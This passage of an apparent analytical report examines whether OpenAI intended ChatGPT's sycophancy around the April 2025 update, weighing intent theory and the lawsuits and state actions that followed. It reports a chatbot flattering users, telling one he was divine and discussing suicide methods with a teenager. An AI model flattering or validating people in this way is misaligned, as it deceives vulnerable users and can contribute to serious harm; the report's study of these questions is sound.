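| Preferring HH partly for its return rate | Negligence or recklessness | Whether anyone suspected that flattery was bringing people back |
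| Launching without a sycophancy test | Probably recklessness | Whether the people deciding had heard the staff discussions of the risk |
| Launching despite the testers' doubts | Anything from negligence to knowledge | Whether they heard "sycophancy" or only that the model felt slightly off |
| Going back to GG | Knowledge | Little, since Altman had just called the last couple of updates too sycophantic |

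The public evidence does not support classifying any of these decisions as purposeful. The return to GG is the best-documented case of OpenAI knowingly giving users a sycophantic model, though it also had its best excuse then, because it needed to replace HH immediately.

The table is about flattery, but a court would usually ask about injury. OpenAI could know that GG flattered people without being practically certain that it would hurt any of them.

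The number of users complicates the question of intent. Suppose, for illustration, that a flattering chatbot seriously harms one user in ten million. Any given user is almost certainly safe, but among 500 million users the expected number of victims is 50, and the chance that nobody gets hurt is about e^−50, which is effectively zero. On these figures, a company that knew the risk would know that it was going to injure someone. American courts have mostly been unwilling to call that intent, since every large carmaker knows that people will die in its cars. The American Law Institute's current restatement of the law of torts recommends limiting the "substantially certain" test to harm to a particular person or a small group in one place. For a product used by much of the world, the realistic legal question is usually whether the company was reckless or negligent.

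### Why harmful side effects sound intentional

Ordinary speakers are less restrictive than lawyers about what counts as intentional. In *Intentional Action and Side Effects in Ordinary Language* (2003), the philosopher Joshua Knobe described giving 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two short stories. In the first, a vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new programme will increase profits and harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care about the environment and only wants the profit. He starts the programme, and the environment suffers. The second story is the same, except that the programme helps the environment.

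Of those who read about the harm, 82% said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally, while only 23% of those who read about the benefit said he had helped it intentionally. Yet his state of mind is the same in both stories, because he expects the effect and doesn't care about it.

Frederick Adams and Annie Steadman replied in 2004 that people call the harm intentional to express blame. They argued that saying "he didn't harm it intentionally" sounds like letting the chairman off, so people avoid saying it, whatever they think was in his mind. Knobe gave this some support in a follow-up, where only about three in ten people said it had been the chairman's *intention* to harm the environment. But blame may not be the whole explanation. Knobe later wrote a version in which the side effect was to break a Nazi racial law, and most people still called it intentional, though few would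 blame anyone for that. Perhaps people react to the breaking of a rule, whether the rule is good or bad.

On either explanation, someone who calls the April flattery deliberate may mean that OpenAI cared more about growth than about the people using ChatGPT. That is a serious charge, but it is different from a claim about what OpenAI's staff wanted.

OpenAI's case is also less clear-cut than the chairman's. He is told plainly what will happen and says he doesn't care, whereas OpenAI received a warning of disputed strength and had published a rule against the behaviour. Knobe's percentages therefore can't be used to predict what people would say about HH. They do suggest that jurors could agree on everything OpenAI knew and still disagree about whether to call its conduct intentional, so much will depend on how judges define intent for them.

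### Whether a company can intend what nobody in it does

So far, this report has treated OpenAI as a single mind. In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that an organisation can hold attitudes that none of its members hold. Their argument rests on how groups combine judgements. Suppose a company launches a model only if it is more capable than the old one, users prefer it, and it behaves well. Three managers vote on each condition separately.

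| | More capable? | Users prefer it? | Behaves well? | Would launch? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First manager | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Second manager | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Third manager | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each point passes by two votes to one, so the company launches the model, even though every manager would have refused. List and Pettit think a group that reliably forms judgements in such ways and acts on them is an agent in its own right, and that people can hold it responsible.

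If they are right, OpenAI could have wanted this even if nobody at OpenAI did. But the example produces an intention to launch, which nobody disputes OpenAI had for HH. For the company to have intended the flattery in this sense, its procedures would have had to make flattery a goal. No one has described such a procedure, and the company's written rule was against flattery.

Under section 3294 of California's Civil Code, a plaintiff seeking punitive damages, which are awarded on top of compensation to punish the defendant, must prove malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence. Malice includes despicable conduct with "willful and conscious disregard" for other people's safety, so an aggravated form of recklessness is enough. But when the defendant is a corporation, the person at fault must be an officer, a director or a managing agent, meaning someone with real authority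 over company policy.

A lawyer therefore has to identify people as well as a procedure. In *Romo v. Ford Motor Co.* (2002), a California appeals court accepted that, in a large company, a lawyer could do this by piecing together what several managing agents had known and done. The US Supreme Court later set that judgment aside so that the state court could reconsider the size of the award. For OpenAI, it could matter a great deal whether the testers' doubts reached anyone senior enough to count as a managing agent.

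### How the Raine family's lawyers argue intent

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Altman in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. Their lawyers said an amendment that October changed the claim from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct (Ostrovsky, 2025, *OpenAI Removed Safeguards Before Teen's Suicide, Amended Lawsuit Claims*).

The new argument rests on OpenAI's written rules for ChatGPT. The *First Amended Complaint*, by the family's lawyers at Edelson PC, recounts that under guidelines from July 2022, ChatGPT was supposed to refuse to discuss self-harm. Under the first Model Spec, from May 2024, it was supposed to give people in distress a space to feel heard, and not to "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025, OpenAI left suicide and self-harm off its list of disallowed content and dealt with them in a section about taking extra care.

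OpenAI made these edits on purpose, but that doesn't mean it intended to injure anyone. There is also an innocent reason for the change, since a flat refusal might leave a suicidal person feeling more alone. The family's lawyers answer that ChatGPT could have told users it was not human and referred them to a person, as a group of clinicians later recommended. OpenAI also kept a rule that ChatGPT must not encourage or enable self-harm. Jay Edelson, one of the lawyers, told Ostrovsky that this rule contradicted the instruction to keep talking. If he is right, the contradiction is better evidence of careless drafting than of a plan.

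The new label also implies more than the legal claim requires. Ostrovsky notes that the family will have to prove OpenAI knew of the risks and disregarded them, which is close to a definition of recklessness. In the amended complaint, Edelson PC still bases the allegation of malice on "conscious disregard" for the safety of young users.

The Model Spec complicates the family's case on sycophancy. The February 2025 version, which they blame for weakening ChatGPT's safeguards, was also the first to include the rule against sycophancy.

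### How plaintiffs use the postmortems

Edelson PC also quotes the short postmortem, in which OpenAI wrote that GPT-4o had "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous". The lawyers present this as an admission that OpenAI engineered the model to flatter. They left out the words "in this update", which begin the original passage, and so turned a statement about one version, HH, into a statement about GPT-4o in general.

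Michael Lines, a Californian with bipolar disorder who survived a suicide attempt, is suing over conversations in which ChatGPT told him he was a divine figure. In Tech Justice Law's *Complaint*, his lawyers write that OpenAI "knew exactly what it was doing", and cite the same passage, in which OpenAI admits that it "did not fully account for" how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. But failing to account for something is nearly the opposite of knowing exactly what one is doing, so the admission is useful evidence of negligence but poor evidence of anything higher on the scale.

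Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026. In Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), the state's lawyers call sycophancy "a design feature" that OpenAI rolled out in 2025 to draw people into longer conversations. They call the chatbot's friend-like manner reckless at best and wilful at worst. They also quote the short postmortem without mentioning that OpenAI presented the behaviour as a mistake. Calling sycophancy a feature assumes that OpenAI intended it, which is what the lawyers need to prove.

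Florida may not need to prove intent. Under its consumer protection law, a business practice can be unfair if it substantially injures consumers, whatever the business intended. The state can seek civil penalties for "willful" violations, which the law defines to include cases where the business should have known its conduct was unfair. A court could therefore call OpenAI's conduct willful on facts that a philosopher would call negligence.

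Eight more states sued on 14 October 2026: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that they filed separately but share lawyers, and that their complaints contain long identical passages. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety. They cite sycophancy as evidence that the company was working to manipulate users and make them dependent. *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that they accuse OpenAI of designing ChatGPT to be overly agreeable.

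The states' main charge concerns a different kind of intent. Even if the flattery was an accident, OpenAI could have misled people by calling ChatGPT safe after learning about it. That charge depends more on what OpenAI knew and said after April 2025 than on how HH came to flatter people.

### OpenAI's defences

OpenAI answered the Raine complaint in November 2025. It argued that Adam's misuse of ChatGPT had caused or contributed to his death, that he had been at risk long before he used it, and that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help. It also pointed out that its terms of use require minors to have a parent's consent. These arguments are mostly about causation. If they succeed, the court may not need to decide what OpenAI intended.

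OpenAI's public reply to the eight states, which *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reprints, was about children. The company cited parental controls, break reminders and other protections, and said that "no system can be perfect". It did not address the charge that it had designed ChatGPT to be agreeable.

Section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code bars companies that develop or use AI from arguing that the AI "autonomously" caused the harm, as Tech Justice Law stresses in the Lines case. OpenAI therefore could not escape liability by saying that the model became sycophantic by itself, though that defence would otherwise suit its account of the April update. The statute still allows OpenAI to argue that it could not have foreseen the harm. OpenAI might also dispute whether the section covers injuries from March 2025, since the law took effect in January 2026.

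### Injuries that came before the April update

The biggest problem with using the short postmortem in these two private cases is that neither Adam Raine nor Lines had used HH, the version OpenAI was apologising for. Raine died on 11 April 2025, thirteen days before OpenAI began rolling it out. Lines attempted suicide in late March, about four weeks before the rollout.

GG doesn't explain much of their conversations either. It came out on 27 March, when Lines's crisis was almost at its worst. His lawyers say that four days earlier, ChatGPT had told him, "You're not crazy. You're consecrated." The Raines' lawyers say that ChatGPT was discussing suicide methods with Adam by January.

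HH's thumbs signal therefore cannot have caused either injury. To connect the postmortem to these cases, the plaintiffs would have to show that earlier versions had the same fault for similar reasons. That is possible, because OpenAI had reportedly been training GPT-4o on users' side-by-side choices since before its launch, but the sentence the plaintiffs quote does not establish it.

The longer postmortem would help them more, because in it OpenAI admits that staff had already been discussing the risk of sycophancy. If those discussions began before 11 April, they are evidence of what the company knew while Adam was alive. The postmortem doesn't date them, but OpenAI's internal messages presumably would.

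Both postmortems are much stronger evidence about people who were harmed later. Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old whose family is also suing, died in July 2025. By then OpenAI had publicly acknowledged that sycophancy raised safety concerns over mental health and emotional over-reliance, and it was still serving GPT-4o as the default model. His family can use the postmortems as proof that OpenAI's own staff had warned it. That supports an argument about conscious disregard, the level of fault they need for punitive damages, but it doesn't show whether anyone wanted the April update to flatter users.

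### Liability without intent

Most of the California plaintiffs can win compensation without proving any state of mind. Under strict product liability, a company is responsible for injuries that a defective product causes, however careful it was. Edelson PC sets out the two tests that California courts use for a defective design. A design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in foreseeable use, or if the design's risks outweigh its benefits. Under the second test, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to justify it.

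If a court applied these tests to flattery, the developer could not defend itself by arguing that training produced a disposition nobody intended, because a defect can be accidental. The plaintiffs would need to show that the flattery helped to cause the injury, which could be difficult, but they would not need to show why the model flattered people.

OpenAI can dispute whether a chatbot's words are a product, because product law developed around objects such as cars and ladders. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product claims against another chatbot company, Character Technologies, to proceed as far as they concerned the design of its app rather than the ideas its chatbots expressed. Sycophancy is hard to place under that distinction, because it results from design but appears only in what the chatbot writes.

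Intent still matters for some claims in California. Reason (2026), in a post on its law blog, The Volokh Conspiracy, about the coordinated cases, lists four that rely on the state's law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. The word "deliberately" raises the question of whose state of mind counts. ChatGPT's messages may read like deliberate encouragement, but a court would have to decide how they could show that OpenAI acted deliberately.

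### Repairs as evidence

Plaintiffs would like to tell a jury that OpenAI withdrew HH and later trained its models to flatter less. Courts generally don't let plaintiffs use a repair to prove fault, because companies might then delay repairs. In California, section 1151 of the Evidence Code excludes evidence of later safety measures when a plaintiff offers it to prove "negligence or culpable conduct".

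In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the Supreme Court of California held that the rule excluding evidence of later repairs does not apply to strict liability. A man hurt in a crash blamed the vehicle's aluminium gearbox housing, and the court let the jury hear that the manufacturer had since switched to iron, which is stronger. The court reasoned that strict liability involves no "culpable conduct". It also reasoned that a company selling thousands of vehicles would be unlikely to risk thousands of lawsuits by continuing to make a dangerous part just to keep one repair out of evidence.

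In the same trial, a plaintiff could use a repair to show that ChatGPT had a defective design but not to show that OpenAI was negligent or malicious. The judge would have to tell the jurors to consider the repair only for the first purpose, which is hard to do. Lines's lawyers say that in October 2025, after OpenAI had changed how ChatGPT handled distress, GPT-4o refused his request to speak as a divine being. Tech Justice Law argues that OpenAI therefore had the means to prevent his delusions all along. Under *Ault*, he could use the change to show that a safer design was possible. The withdrawal of HH is much less useful to him, because he wasn't using that version when he was hurt.

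The postmortems are harder to classify under section 1151, which covers measures that would have made the accident less likely. An explanation of what went wrong is not obviously a measure, and California's evidence rules generally allow a party's own statements to be used against it. OpenAI might answer that its explanations were part of the repair, and that punishing candour would discourage companies from publishing such explanations. The statute's wording makes the first argument look weak. The second is a reasonable worry, since most of what outsiders know about HH comes from what OpenAI chose to write down.

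### Where the cases and the subpoena stand

On 30 January 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy of the San Francisco Superior Court ordered the California lawsuits coordinated so that one judge could handle their shared questions. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) counts 12 cases and reports that Murphy paused them until a trial judge took over. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counts 13. In the court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), Murphy declined to include one case for the time being, which may explain the difference.

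The group, which includes the Raine and Shamblin cases, has probably grown since. The non-profit Tech Justice Law and its partners filed four more suits in San Francisco on 14 October 2026, and Bernard and Hendrix report that the non-profit expects these to join the group. On 1 December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* described families who were still learning whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible. No court in the coordinated cases appears to have ruled on what OpenAI intended. A related federal case, over a man who killed his mother and himself, is also going ahead after a judge refused in April 2026 to delay it because of a parallel state case, according to Law360's *Emily Lyons v. OpenAi Foundation et al* (2025).

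An investigation may have a better chance than a lawsuit of producing new evidence about the April update. eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* reported that New York's attorney general, Letitia James, served OpenAI with a subpoena on behalf of 42 states on 12 June 2026. The subpoena covers advertising, health data, the treatment of minors and older people, how OpenAI keeps users engaged, and sycophancy. *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation*, a commentary by The Innovation Attorney, traces the sycophancy item to the April update.

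A subpoena is a demand for records, so it proves nothing about OpenAI's conduct. But records on sycophancy and engagement could include the weight of the thumbs signal, the behaviour of the candidates that lost to HH and the notes from the launch meeting. These would help more than anything in the complaints to place the April decisions on the scale. OpenAI told reporters that it took the states' concerns seriously and would cooperate, according to Ynetnews' *IPO-bound OpenAI hit with new probe over ChatGPT safety practices*. Neither the company nor the attorneys general appears to have made any of the records public.
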